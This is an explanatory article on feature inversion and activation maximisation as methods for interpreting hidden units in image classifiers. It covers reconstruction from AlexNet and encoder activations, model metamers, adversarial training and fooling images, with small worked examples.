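# Synthetic inputs and feature inversion for interpreting hidden units, and the reliance on human viewers

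## Hidden units and two ways of asking what they respond to

Feature inversion and activation maximisation are two methods for studying a trained neural network by computing an input for it instead of collecting one. Feature inversion takes the numbers a network produces partway through processing an image and reconstructs an image from them. Activation maximisation builds an image that activates one component of the network as strongly as possible. Both methods were developed on networks that classify photographs, where the result is something a person can look at, and researchers have since tried to apply them to text. The pictures have shaped many people's ideas of what such networks learn, though it is disputed whether they deserve that influence.

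### A small image classifier

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of steps called layers. Each layer does simple arithmetic on the numbers from the previous layer, using weights, which are numbers learned in training. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers.

Wang, Turko and colleagues (2020) trained a small network called Tiny VGG for *CNN Explainer*, a teaching tool that runs in a web browser. The network takes a colour photograph of 64 by 64 pixels, or 12,288 numbers (a red, a green and a blue value for every pixel), and outputs a score for each of ten classes, such as ladybug, school bus, koala and espresso. It correctly classifies 70.8% of photographs outside its training set.

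Tiny VGG is a convolutional network with four convolutional layers. A convolutional layer holds a set of filters, which are small grids of weights. Each filter slides across the image, and at every position the layer multiplies the weights by the numbers underneath, adds up the products and a constant, and replaces the total with zero if it is negative. The grid of results from one filter is a channel. After every second convolutional layer, a pooling layer shrinks the channels by keeping only the largest number in each two-by-two block. The network computes its ten scores from the final ten channels of 13 by 13 numbers, or 1,690 numbers in total.

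Each number in such a grid is the output of one neuron, at one position in one channel. Terminology varies between papers. Wang and colleagues call a whole channel a neuron, while Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, call a channel a unit and average over all its positions. "Unit" can refer to either a single neuron or an averaged channel. A unit's activation is its output for a particular input.

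A neuron's receptive field is the part of the image that can affect its activation at all. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) gives a formula for its width:

$$r = 1 + \sum_{l} (k_l - 1)\prod_{i<l} s_i$$

Here $k_l$ is the width of the filter or pooling window in layer $l$, and $s_i$ is the number of positions the window in layer $i$ moves at each step. With the three-by-three filters of Tiny VGG, the receptive fields in the four convolutional layers are 3, 5, 10 and 14 pixels across. So even a neuron in the deepest of these layers depends on less than 5% of the picture's area, and can't be responding to the whole of a school bus that fills the frame.

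### Guessing a stimulus and computing one

The term "receptive field" comes from physiology, and so does the practice of looking for the input that a single unit responds to most strongly. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) traces the idea of a "preferred stimulus" to the experiments that David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel began in 1958, when they recorded from single cells in the visual cortex of anaesthetised cats.

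Hubel and Wiesel did not know at first which stimuli would make cells in a cat's visual cortex respond. They started with small spots of light and dark, which worked well on cells in the retina, but for about a month they got very little response from the cortex. In his Nobel lecture, *Evolution of Ideas on the Primary Visual Cortex, 1955-1978*, Hubel (1981) describes one cell that they recorded from for nine hours. For the first three or four hours they "got absolutely nowhere". Then the cell began to fire rapidly as they pushed a glass slide with a black dot on it into the projector. It was responding to the faint straight shadow that the edge of the glass cast on the retina, not to the dot, and it did so only when the shadow lay within a narrow range of orientations. According to *The life of the cortical column* (Haueis, 2016), a history of the research that followed, orientation guided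 their work from that moment on.

Hubel and Wiesel came to rely on trial and error instead of luck. In *Receptive Fields of Single Neurones in the Cat's Striate Cortex* (1959), they report that when small spots failed, they changed the size, shape and orientation of the stimulus "until a clear response was evoked". They recorded several hundred cells and based the paper on 45, each studied for two to nine hours. One cell responded weakly to a small spot in the middle of its receptive field and not at all to a large spot covering the whole field. A narrow vertical slit of light produced a strong response, but the same slit turned horizontal produced none. They proposed that light in the central strip excited the cell and light on either side inhibited it, so the effects of a large spot cancelled out.

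A filter can do the same. Take an invented three-by-three filter for grey images, with weights of +2 down the middle column and −1 down both sides. One bright pixel in the centre gives 2, a bright vertical bar gives 6, and a horizontal bar or a uniformly bright patch gives 0. A person who could only show patterns and note the output would have to find the vertical bar by chance, as Hubel and Wiesel more or less did, but a person who can read the weights can work it out. As long as the total is above zero, the output rises by 2 for every step of brightness added to a middle pixel and falls by 1 for every step added to a side pixel, so brightening the middle and darkening the sides raises the output.

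Those rates of change are derivatives, and deep networks have them too. Every layer multiplies, adds or takes a maximum, so the chain rule gives the rate at which any activation, however deep in the network, changes with each of the 12,288 input numbers. (The derivative isn't defined at a few isolated points, such as exactly zero, but this makes no practical difference.) For a deep unit the rates depend on the current image, so the researcher changes the image a little, recomputes them, and repeats. Physiologists in 1958 couldn't do this with a cat. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the procedure is close to ordinary training, except that it changes the input instead of changing the weights to improve the output.

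### What a layer keeps, and what drives a unit

Suppose a researcher feeds a photograph of a ladybug into Tiny VGG and records the 1,690 numbers in the last pooling layer. Feature inversion is the search for an image that produces those same numbers, without reference to the original photograph. Since the input has 12,288 numbers, many different images must produce the same 1,690, and whatever differs among those images is information that the layer has lost. If the reconstructions all had a red shell but its position varied by a pixel or two, that would suggest that the layer keeps the colour and drops the exact position. Feature inversion is therefore a way to study how much of one particular input a whole layer retains.

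Activation maximisation needs no photograph. The researcher picks a unit, writes $a(x)$ for its activation on an image $x$, and looks for

$$x^* = \arg\max_x a(x)$$

usually starting from random noise. The result describes the unit and doesn't depend on any picture somebody happened to have. Left to itself the search tends to end in patterns that look like noise, so practitioners add constraints that make the image readable, and activation maximisation with such constraints goes by the name of feature visualisation.

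The survey *How Convolutional Neural Networks See the World* (Qin, Yu and colleagues, 2018) makes the same distinction, with inversion used to find what a layer preserves and activation maximisation to find what most strongly activates a single neuron. Answering one question doesn't answer the other. A layer might preserve the ladybug's position very well, with the information spread across all its channels, without containing any single unit that anyone would describe as responding to position. Similarly, ten striking pictures, one for each channel in Tiny VGG's last layer, would not show whether a photograph could be rebuilt from the ten channels together.

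### Photographs and heat maps

A more obvious way to find out what drives a unit is to run a large collection of photographs through the network and look at the ones that activate it most. This dataset search takes little compute for Tiny VGG, which has about 5,000 training photographs across its ten classes. Nguyen and colleagues list its drawbacks. It requires a pass over a large image set for each unit, the most informative image may not be in the set, and viewers have to reduce many pictures to one description. The most important drawback for what follows is ambiguity. If a bird on a branch activates a unit, viewers can't tell from the photograph whether the bird or the branch is responsible. The common practice of looking at the top nine images may not help, because all nine can come from just one of several kinds of image that activate the unit.

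*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) describes saliency maps, also called heat maps, as showing how important each pixel is to the classification decision. For a photograph that Tiny VGG has labelled "ladybug", the map might highlight the shell but not the leaf. Because the map explains only one decision about one photograph, we can learn little from it about how a unit in the third layer would respond to a koala.

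The case for synthetic images rests largely on the bird-and-branch problem. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, argue that optimisation separates the causes of a unit's behaviour from things that merely accompany them. Zimmermann and colleagues illustrate the point with dogs. In photographs, dog eyes nearly always come with dog faces, so a collection of strongly activating photographs will contain both, whichever of the two the unit responds to. An image built up from noise contains only what raised the activation, so if eyes are enough, there is no reason for a face to appear. The search can also arrive at an input that nobody has photographed, and it doesn't require the training set, which outsiders often can't get.

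Zimmermann and colleagues set out this argument about how the method ought to work in order to test it on people. Olah and colleagues themselves describe a weakness in it. The constraints that make the images readable also reintroduce assumptions about real photographs, and stronger constraints carry a greater risk of reintroducing the misleading correlations too. For example, a search that can only produce realistic dogs will again show eyes together with faces.

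Photographs also have an advantage. Olah and colleagues concede that a dataset contains inputs that activate a unit weakly or moderately as well as strongly, whereas optimisation generally gives one extreme example. Borowski and colleagues make the related criticism that an image that maximises a unit's activation can miss a feature that reliably brings the unit to, say, 70% of its maximum.

### Units that respond to several things

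Often a unit doesn't respond to just one thing. Olah and colleagues show a unit in GoogLeNet, a much larger image classifier, whose synthetic images include cats, foxes and the bodies of cars. A unit that responds strongly to several unrelated features is called polysemantic. They took such cases as a sign that single neurons may be the wrong thing to study, and considered directions in activation space instead. If a layer has ten channels, its activations at one position are a list of ten numbers, or a point in a ten-dimensional space. Each channel is one axis of that space, and a mixture such as "a lot of channel 2, some of channel 7" is also a direction. In their experience, random directions often looked interpretable too, though less often than the axes did. In 2017 they wrote that they had "almost no clue how to select meaningful directions".

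Sparse autoencoders are a later attempt to find such directions by training. A sparse autoencoder is an additional network that receives a layer's activations $a$ and has to reproduce them as a sum of directions $d_i$ from a long list that it learns:

$$a \approx b + \sum_i z_i d_i$$

where $b$ is a fixed offset and the training procedure keeps nearly all the coefficients $z_i$ at zero for any one input. Each entry in the list is a latent, with $d_i$ as its direction and $z_i$ as its activation. Since only a few latents are active at a time, each one tends to stand for something narrower than a neuron does, and people often find it easier to interpret. A latent's activation has derivatives with respect to the input like any other, so a researcher can run activation maximisation on it without changing the method.

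### Who says what the picture shows

These methods produce a picture, and a person has to look at it and say what it shows. Olah and colleagues give an example in which the natural interpretation is wrong. The image they computed for one unit had two eyes and downward curves, and a viewer could easily have concluded that the unit responded to the tops of dogs' heads. They then computed several images for the same unit, adding a term that pushed the images to differ from one another, and some of these had no eyes. Fur texture was a better description of what the unit responded to. The photographs that activated the unit broadly fit this description, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur.

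People also influence the pictures at an earlier stage. According to an undated essay from Explainable Intelligent Systems, a research project on making AI systems understandable, the algorithm adjusts the pixels to raise the activation, while the researchers adjust the algorithm and keep the changes that make the pictures more intelligible to them. A method selected this way will tend to produce intelligible pictures, so we shouldn't infer from them that the network itself is intelligible. The essay suggests that the pictures show the most intelligible facet of what a unit does. A viewer who recognises a dog in one of them still has to find out how much of the dog comes from the unit and how much from the people who tuned the search.

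## Rebuilding an image from a layer's activations

Let $\Phi(x)$ be the list of activations that a layer produces for an image $x$, and let $\Phi_0$ be the list for one particular photograph. Feature inversion looks for an $x$ that makes $\Phi(x)$ close to $\Phi_0$. As with the ladybug in Tiny VGG, there are usually many such images. The later layers receive only the activations, so they respond alike to all of these images. The whole set therefore describes the layer, rather than any single reconstruction.

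A method can return only one or a few of the images that fit a layer's activations, so the result depends heavily on its selection rule. For example, an image might have two pixels, $x_1$ and $x_2$, where 0 is black and 1 is white, and the layer might have a single unit that adds them, so $\Phi(x) = x_1 + x_2$. If the activation is 1, then (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.3, 0.7) all fit, and so does (5, −4), which isn't a possible image. A researcher who wants to avoid such extremes can add a penalty on $x_1^2 + x_2^2$. The penalty is 1 at (1, 0) and 0.5 at (0.5, 0.5), the lowest value for any image that fits, so the method returns two equal grey pixels.

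The alternative is to learn from examples. Suppose the only real images in this tiny world are (1, 0) and (0, 1), equally often, and a decoder is trained to predict the image from the activation with the smallest average squared error. The activation is 1 for both images, so it doesn't distinguish them. If the decoder always outputs (1, 0), its squared error is 0 half the time and 2 the other half, or 1 on average. If it outputs (0.5, 0.5), the error is 0.5 every time. So the trained decoder also returns (0.5, 0.5), an image that never occurs. The penalty favours grey because its values are small, and the decoder returns grey because it is the average of the real images. A viewer could not tell from either result that every real image has one white pixel and one black one.

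### Searching over the pixels

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, used penalties. Their network was a close copy of AlexNet, an early image classifier trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs from the ImageNet collection. It has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones, in which every unit receives every number from the layer before. They minimised

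$$\frac{\|\Phi(\sigma x) - \Phi_0\|^2}{\|\Phi_0\|^2} + \lambda_\alpha \sum_{p} |x_p|^6 + \lambda_V \sum_{i,j} \left[(x_{i,j+1} - x_{i,j})^2 + (x_{i+1,j} - x_{i,j})^2\right]^{\beta/2}$$

The first term measures how far the image's activations are from the target. Dividing by the size of the target puts all layers on a similar scale, and the constant $\sigma$ gives the image the brightness range of ordinary photographs. The second term keeps all pixel values $p$ within that range. Because it uses the sixth power, it hardly affects moderate values, but doubling a value multiplies its penalty by 64. The third term, total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, which discourages speckle. With $\beta = 1$, reconstructions from layers that skip positions contained isolated spikes. Setting $\beta = 2$ removed the spikes but washed out the edges.

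The search starts from random noise. At each step, the computer calculates the derivative of the sum with respect to every pixel and moves the pixels slightly in the direction that reduces the sum. It also mixes in a decaying average of its earlier moves (momentum) to smooth the path. Every few hundred steps, it divides the step size by ten, until the image stops changing.

Mahendran and Vedaldi reconstructed 100 photographs from the activations at each of 20 stages of the network, counting each operation as a stage. With the settings they chose, the error ranged from 8.5% to 25.7% of the typical distance between the activations of two different photographs. Reconstructions from the first few stages were almost copies of the photographs, and those from the later convolutional layers were still faithful but increasingly fuzzy. The input has 154,587 numbers, but the fully connected layers have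 only 4,096, and the last of them 1,000. Reconstructions from these layers were collections of parts that resembled parts of the original but were not the same. A photograph of a flamingo, for example, produced several flamingos, or pieces of them, at different positions and sizes. Activations in the deep layers apparently encoded what was in the picture but not where it was or how many times it appeared.

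These pictures depend heavily on the penalties. The weight on total variation was a hundred times larger for the deep layers than for the shallow ones, and Mahendran and Vedaldi chose it partly by eye to get images that would be meaningful to a viewer. In the last layer, the lightest smoothing they tried gave an error of 5.3%, against 8.5% for the heavy smoothing they settled on. When they lowered the weight considerably, the images still matched the activations very accurately but barely resembled anything natural. So the images that produce nearly the same activations in the deep layers include many noisy ones, and these matched the activations better than the smoother images did.

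### Training a decoder

Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained a second network to go from activations back to pixels, using ImageNet photographs and the squared error between the original and the guess. As in the two-pixel case, the best such decoder returns an average,

$$\hat{f}(\Phi_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,x \mid \Phi(x) = \Phi_0\,\right]$$

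taken over all natural images that could have produced $\Phi_0$. Where those images agree the average is sharp, and where they differ it is blurred, so the blur is itself a rough indication of what the layer has lost. The decoder is expensive to train but then takes about 5 milliseconds per image, compared with 6 seconds for the pixel search.

Reconstructions from AlexNet's last layer, the 1,000 class scores, were blurry but surprisingly had roughly the right colours, and large objects were in roughly the right places. Mahendran and Vedaldi's reconstructions from the deep layers had lost both. The most likely explanation is that colour and position affect these activations only slightly. An image with the wrong colours can then produce activations within 10 or 20% of the target, which is close enough for the pixel search, but a decoder trained on a million examples can learn to use the small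 differences.

But the decoder might also have supplied the colours itself, as Dosovitskiy and Brox show it can. They trained decoders for older, hand-designed descriptions of images, such as HOG, which records the directions of edges in small cells. They computed these descriptions from greyscale copies, so the descriptions contained no colour, but the decoders still coloured grass, trees, sky and sea correctly. Where the descriptions gave no clue to the colour, as with some pictures of people, the decoders left areas grey, and they occasionally produced a wrong colour.

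"Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks" tests whether the colour in a reconstruction comes from the activations or from the decoder's training on typical images. A photograph of a red apple was shifted in hue to make a green and a blue version, and AlexNet's class scores for each were decoded. The reconstructions kept the colours. A decoder that relied only on what apples usually look like would have had no reason to produce a blue one, so the scores must contain information about colour. The decoder was also run on only the five largest scores, and then on all the others with those five set to zero. The quality of the reconstruction depended mostly on the small scores of the other 995 classes. In the first fully connected layer, setting all the non-zero activations to a single value hardly changed the reconstruction, so nearly all the information there is in which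 units are active.

When Dosovitskiy and Brox trained AlexNet's weights along with the decoder, they could reconstruct the image almost perfectly from the fifth convolutional layer. The difference between these reconstructions and those from the ordinary AlexNet is an estimate of how much information a network discards because it is trained to classify images, not reconstruct them.

To get rid of the blur, Dosovitskiy and Brox (2016), in *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks*, replaced the squared pixel error with a weighted sum of three losses:

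$$L = w_1 L_{\text{feature}} + w_2 L_{\text{adversarial}} + w_3 L_{\text{pixel}}$$

The feature loss measures the difference between a comparison network's activations for the original and for the reconstruction. The adversarial loss comes from a discriminator network, which is trained alongside the decoder to distinguish reconstructions from real photographs, while the decoder is trained to produce reconstructions that the discriminator classifies as real. The third loss is the old pixel error. Without the adversarial loss, the reconstructions were very noisy. Without the feature loss, they were sharp but showed objects that had not been in the photograph, because any natural-looking picture that roughly fitted the blur would satisfy the two remaining losses. Leaving out the pixel error did less harm, though training became less stable and artefacts appeared at the borders.

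They measured the error in two places, between the images and between the activations, each as a percentage of the typical distance between two different photographs:

| Method | Fifth convolutional layer (image / activations) | First fully connected layer | Second fully connected layer | Class scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel search, Mahendran and Vedaldi | 71 / 19 | 80 / 19 | 82 / 16 | 84 / 9 |
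| Averaging decoder, Dosovitskiy and Brox | 35 / – | 51 / – | 56 / – | 58 / – |
| Three losses, Dosovitskiy and Brox | 43 / 37 | 55 / 48 | 61 / 45 | 63 / 29 |

The pixel search finds images that match the original's activations but not its pixels. The table doesn't give activation errors for the averaging decoder, but a version of the new decoder trained only on pixel error had an image error of 46% and an activation error of 79% in the first fully connected layer. The blurred average's activations in AlexNet were therefore nearly as different from the original's as an unrelated photograph's would be. An average of images that all match the activations may not match them itself. For example, if the unit in the two-pixel layer takes the larger pixel instead of the sum, (1, 0) and (0, 1) both give 1, but their average gives 0.5.

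In the two-pixel world, a discriminator would quickly learn to reject (0.5, 0.5). The decoder would then have to output (1, 0) or (0, 1). It would be wrong half the time, and its wrong images would look as convincing as its right ones. It would also give the same answer every time, because none of the three losses rewards producing different images from the same activations.

### Matching images that people cannot recognise

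Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, tested with human participants whether images that fit $\Phi_0$, and so are alike for the network, are also alike for people. In the study of perception, metamers are stimuli that differ physically but that an observer can't tell apart, such as two mixtures of light that look like the same yellow. A model metamer is an input that produces nearly the same activations as a given photograph or sound at some stage of a network. Feather and colleagues made each of theirs by pixel search from noise, with 24,000 steps, and left out the smoothing penalties because these would have hidden the differences they were looking for. They kept a metamer only if its activations matched the original's far better than the activations of random pairs matched each other,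 and the network gave the metamer and the original the same label.

The image experiments used 400 photographs from 16 categories, such as bear, clock and truck. Online participants saw a photograph or a metamer for 300 milliseconds, then a noise pattern, and then clicked on one of 16 icons, so guessing would give 6.25% correct. In an earlier laboratory version, people got 88.8% of ordinary photographs right, and the online participants did at least as well. For most networks, people could fully recognise metamers from the early stages, which looked much like the original photographs. Recognition fell with depth in all ten standard networks in the first two experiments, and was close to chance at the latest stages. Many of the late metamers looked like noise, and people's wrong answers had no detectable pattern. The networks still recognised the metamers as well as they recognised the photographs.

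Feather and colleagues found the same result for hearing. They built metamers of two-second speech clips for two networks trained to recognise words, then asked participants to identify the word in the middle of each clip from 793 options. Recognition again dropped markedly with depth, and metamers from the late stages sounded like noise. Metamers from networks trained without labels, or trained to rely on shape instead of texture, were no more recognisable than those from the classifiers.

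Other networks usually couldn't recognise metamers generated from a standard network's late layers either, and they mostly had trouble with the same ones as people did. This suggests that much of what a network ignores is specific to that network and not required by the task. For example, classifying objects requires ignoring the viewing angle to some extent, but it doesn't require classifying a particular pattern of noise as a bear.

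These results are consistent with the decoder that recovered colour and layout from class scores, because the two methods choose from different sets of candidates. The class scores narrow down the possibilities quite far if only natural photographs are considered. But nearly all possible arrangements of pixels are noise, and an enormous number of images that no camera would ever take fit the same scores. A search that starts from noise with no penalty tends to end at one of these images.

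### Networks trained to resist small changes

In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) had already made the unpenalised search produce recognisable images by changing the network instead of the search. They altered one photograph until its activations in the second-to-last layer matched those of another. In an ordinary network, the altered photograph still looked almost exactly like the original, because changes that were invisible or nearly so were enough to give it the activations of a different picture.

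The altered photograph is closely related to an adversarial example, an image with a tiny change that makes a classifier give the wrong answer. The usual defence is to train on such changes:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon} L_\theta(x + \delta,\, y)\right]$$

For each training image $x$ with label $y$, the inner step looks for the change $\delta$, no larger than $\varepsilon$, that does most damage to the classification, and the outer step adjusts the weights $\theta$ so that the network classifies the changed image correctly. Engstrom and colleagues trained networks of the ResNet-50 design in this way and repeated the search. Now the result resembled the second photograph, whichever photograph they started from and even when they started from noise, and they used no penalty at all. It also worked for kinds of object that the training set did not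 contain. When they forced the search to stay near the starting photograph, it could not get close to the target activations until they allowed changes much larger than $\varepsilon$. So the training had done more than protect a small neighbourhood around each image. It had closed off most of the shortcuts that an ordinary network leaves open. (There is some cost in accuracy, though a small one.)

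Feather and colleagues found that, in every comparison of vision networks, people recognised the metamers of adversarially trained networks significantly more often than those of ordinary ones. Training with random changes of the same size did not have this effect. Adversarial training also made the speech networks' metamers more recognisable in nearly all cases, most clearly when it altered an intermediate, ear-like representation of the sound rather than the sound wave. But metamers from the late stages never became fully recognisable, and people choosing from only 16 options can score above chance on badly distorted images. Feather and colleagues also found that Mahendran and Vedaldi's penalties made an ordinary AlexNet's metamers more recognisable, though less so than adversarial training did.

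It is not clear why adversarial training helps. Across 25 adversarially trained vision networks, resistance to attack did not significantly predict how recognisable the metamers were (a correlation of 0.31). Two modified AlexNets resisted attacks equally well, but the one with filters that blur the image before each reduction in resolution had much more recognisable metamers. A readable reconstruction from an adversarially trained network is also evidence only about that network, since an ordinary network with the same design and training photographs may still accept noise.

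### Current image encoders

AlexNet is now mainly of historical interest. Most current image systems use an encoder, a network that turns an image into a grid of vectors for other models to work with, and many encoders are vision transformers. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, represents each patch by a vector, and combines information across the vectors at each layer. This doesn't necessarily compress the image. Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues (2025) point out in *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* that a common design turns 224 × 224 × 3 pixel values into 14 × 14 × 768 activations, and both come to 150,528 numbers. If such an encoder loses information, the cause is its training rather than a lack of room.

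Allakhverdov and colleagues trained averaging decoders, of the kind Dosovitskiy and Brox introduced, on 115,000 photographs. They mainly compared SigLIP and SigLIP2, two encoders with the same architecture. SigLIP was trained only to match images with their captions. SigLIP2 was also trained to write captions, fill in hidden parts of images and give consistent outputs for different views of an image. The reconstructions from SigLIP2 were closer to the originals at all four image sizes they tried, as measured with two encoders, one of which was a SigLIP2 model. The training data differed slightly (English only for SigLIP, multilingual for SigLIP2), but the result fits what they saw in a wider set of encoders. Training on tasks about the image itself preserved more of the image, and so did higher resolution.

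They also edited the activations before decoding them. They took 1,024 photographs, made a copy of each with red and blue swapped, and computed a single matrix that turns the activations of the originals into those of the copies. When they applied this matrix at every patch to the activations of new photographs, the decoder produced those photographs with red and blue swapped. The decoder had not been trained on any such swap, so the regularity must lie in the encoder's activations.

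Other recent methods sample one of the possible images instead of averaging them. In *FeatInv*, Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2025) fed the last grid of activations from each of three classifiers into a pretrained diffusion model, which produces an image by removing noise step by step. They then ran each classifier on its own reconstructions. The top label matched the one for the original photograph in 63% of cases for ResNet50, an older convolutional network, 76% for the more recent ConvNeXt, and 81% for SwinV2, a vision transformer.

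They then averaged the grid over all positions before decoding, and the figures fell to between 18% and 23%. The classifiers themselves use these averages to choose the label, so the information was there and the diffusion model failed to use it. A poor reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that a layer has lost information. In *Readout Representation* (2025), one way of inverting the CLIP encoder often gave a patch of uniform colour, which doesn't establish that CLIP encodes nothing else. Similarly, when *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (2026) ran a plain vision transformer backwards using only its derivatives, the output had a correlation of −0.04 with the input image. With small trained corrections between the layers, the correlation rose to 0.22.

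The most accurate current results come from *Conditioning Source and Velocity* (Perera, Merlos and colleagues, 2026), which inverted five networks, including ConvNeXt, SigLIP 2 and DINOv3. The method first predicts the average of the images that fit the activations and the spread around that average. It then draws a random starting point from that range and moves it in small steps towards a plausible image, using the activations at each step. In the two-pixel world, a method like this should return (1, 0) about half the time and (0, 1) the other half, which correctly reflects what the layer leaves open. The CLIP encoder classified the reconstructions the same way as the originals in 79 to 81% of cases, depending on the network.

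With only a single step, Perera and colleagues' method should in theory return the blurred average. For ConvNeXt, the single-step images were slightly closer to the originals pixel by pixel than the 20-step images, but two and a half times as far away by a standard measure of how different two images look to people (0.42 against 0.17). The additional steps supply detail that the activations don't determine. This makes the picture more useful to a viewer, but the viewer can't tell which details came from the layer and which from the generator. Drawing several samples for the same activations helps, since the activations don't determine any detail that changes between samples.

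### Present is not the same as used

A good reconstruction proves that a layer contains information, provided that the decoder could not have guessed it, but not that the network uses that information. Suppose the two-pixel layer has one unit for the sum $x_1 + x_2$ and one for the difference $x_1 - x_2$. Half the sum of the two activations is $x_1$ and half their difference is $x_2$, so inversion can recover both pixels exactly. But if the next layer gives the second unit a weight of zero, the difference between the pixels has no effect on the output. The reconstruction is the same whatever that weight is, because inversion does not use the later layers.

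An experiment that Perera and colleagues ran for a different purpose suggests that real networks carry a lot of such unused information. They heavily compressed ConvNeXt's activations, as one might before sending them over a network connection, and retrained their decoder on the compressed version. The classifier's accuracy fell by only 0.8 points, from 86.4%, but the reconstructions became much worse. A score for how well an off-the-shelf model could outline the objects in them dropped from 66 to 38. Most of the information lost in compression had helped to rebuild the image but was not needed to classify it.

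To find out what a network uses, a researcher has to change the activations and watch the output. *From Preimage Search To Source-Grounded Feature Inversion* (2026) pairs reconstructions, which show what selected activations correspond to in the image, with interventions that test whether those activations matter. In all 48 combinations of network, layer and group size, intervening on the groups of features that most favoured the network's prediction reduced its lead over the alternatives more than intervening on matched random groups did. This larger drop is the evidence that the network relies on these features, while the reconstructions only help a person see what the features are.

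## Computing an image that drives one unit

In practice, activation maximisation looks for an image that activates the unit strongly and that the researcher also finds acceptable as an image. The usual objective combines the two aims:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \left[\, f(x) - \lambda R(x) \,\right]$$

Here $f(x)$ is the number the researcher wants to raise, usually the unit's activation. The regulariser $R(x)$ is large for images the researcher wants to avoid, and $\lambda$ sets its weight.

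The search adjusts the pixels step by step, as in feature inversion, but in the direction that raises the objective. This is gradient ascent:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta \left[\, \nabla f(x_t) - \lambda \nabla R(x_t) \,\right]$$

$\nabla$ stands for the derivatives with respect to all the pixels, and $\eta$ is the step size. The network's weights stay frozen. The loop ends when the activation stops rising or after a fixed number of steps.

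Erhan, Bengio and colleagues introduced the method and its name in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009). They used a constraint instead of a penalty, rescaling the image after every step to the average length of the training images (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values). Their networks were small and had learned without labels, from 28-by-28-pixel handwritten digits or 12-by-12-pixel patches of natural images. They ran the search from nine random starting images per unit, and to their surprise most runs ended at roughly the same pattern. They also measured how the other units responded to each unit's pattern, and found that it mostly activated the unit they had made it for. But with patches of 20 by 20 pixels, the runs no longer ended at a single pattern, and they suspected that the method had worked so well because the data were so simple.

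Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the idea to a large classifier with 1,000 ImageNet classes. Starting from a blank image, they maximised a class score minus $\lambda$ times the image's squared $L_2$ norm. A person could name parts of some of the resulting images, such as dog faces, fox ears and cup handles, and often several versions of the object appeared in one image.

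### A unit with two pixels

For example, suppose a unit computes $f(x) = 3x_1 + 4x_2$ from an image of two pixels, and the penalty is 2.5 times the squared length. The derivatives of the objective are $3 - 5x_1$ and $4 - 5x_2$. With a step size of 0.1 and a start at (0, 0), the first step goes to (0.3, 0.4), where the derivatives are 1.5 and 2. The second step therefore goes to (0.45, 0.6). Each step halves the distance to (0.6, 0.8), so the image converges to that point, where the activation is 5.

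The resulting image is the unit's weights, (3, 4), scaled down to length 1. Erhan and colleagues' constraint would give the same image with the length set to 1, and they note that the best pattern for a first-layer unit is always proportional to its filter. A smaller penalty would give a longer vector in the same direction, so for a linear unit the penalty only controls the picture's contrast. Without any penalty, the activation would increase by 2.5 at every step without limit.

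Now suppose that in all natural images the second pixel is 0 and the first lies between −1 and 1. The highest activation any natural image can produce is 3, at (1, 0). A search through photographs would return that image, and a viewer would conclude that the unit responds to the first pixel. Activation maximisation returns (0.6, 0.8), which lies outside the data because its second pixel is not 0, and that pixel produces most of the activation.

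The synthetic image correctly describes the function $3x_1 + 4x_2$, but it's a poor guide to what the unit does in use. The weight of 4 may also be meaningless, because ordinary training changes each weight in proportion to the input it multiplies. If the second pixel is always 0, the second weight keeps its random initial value.

### Why the unconstrained search ends in noise

Something similar probably happens in real networks. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, so photographs contain little fine speckle, and training has little effect on how a network responds to it. The search can also have a large total effect on a unit by moving each of Tiny VGG's 12,288 input numbers in the direction that raises the unit's activation, even if each change is too small to see.

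Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, produced unrecognisable images that classifiers labelled with high confidence. They began with an evolutionary algorithm, which makes random changes to images and keeps the ones that a classifier scores highest. For a network that reads handwritten digits, the algorithm took fewer than 50 generations to produce images that looked nothing like digits but that the network labelled with 99.99% confidence. AlexNet was harder to fool when the algorithm changed pixels independently. After 20,000 generations the median confidence was only 21.59%, though 45 of the 1,000 classes had an image that scored at least 99%. When the algorithm could draw regular patterns such as stripes and repeated shapes, the median reached 88.11% after 5,000 generations. Gradient ascent also produced mostly unrecognisable images with 99.99%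 confidence, so these "fooling images" aren't specific to evolutionary search.

Nguyen and colleagues had hoped that the images would be recognisable. Their main explanation is that a classifier learns where the boundaries between classes lie, but not which images are likely to occur. The region it assigns to "starfish" can be much larger than the part that contains photographs of starfish, and the search can go far into the rest. This matches the two-pixel example, where the unit's formula applies everywhere but the data lie on a single line.

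Many of the regular fooling images, however, had something distinctive of the class, like red stitching on a white background for "baseball". A second AlexNet, which differed only in its random starting weights, gave them the same top label as the first about 64% of the time. So the search exploits some features that are related to the class and shared between networks, and others that are specific to one set of weights.

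The architecture also contributes to the fine patterns. According to *Feature Visualization*, pooling layers and convolutions that skip positions produce checkerboard patterns in the derivatives, and the search copies these into the image. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert add that they don't fully understand why the noise forms.

### Choosing what to maximise

The choice of $f$ affects the picture as much as the regulariser does. Maximising a neuron at one position gives a patch no larger than its receptive field. Most of the pictures in *Feature Visualization* maximise a whole channel instead, which rewards the same pattern at every position and so tends to fill the image with copies. A picture of a dozen eyes therefore doesn't show that the channel responds to groups of eyes.

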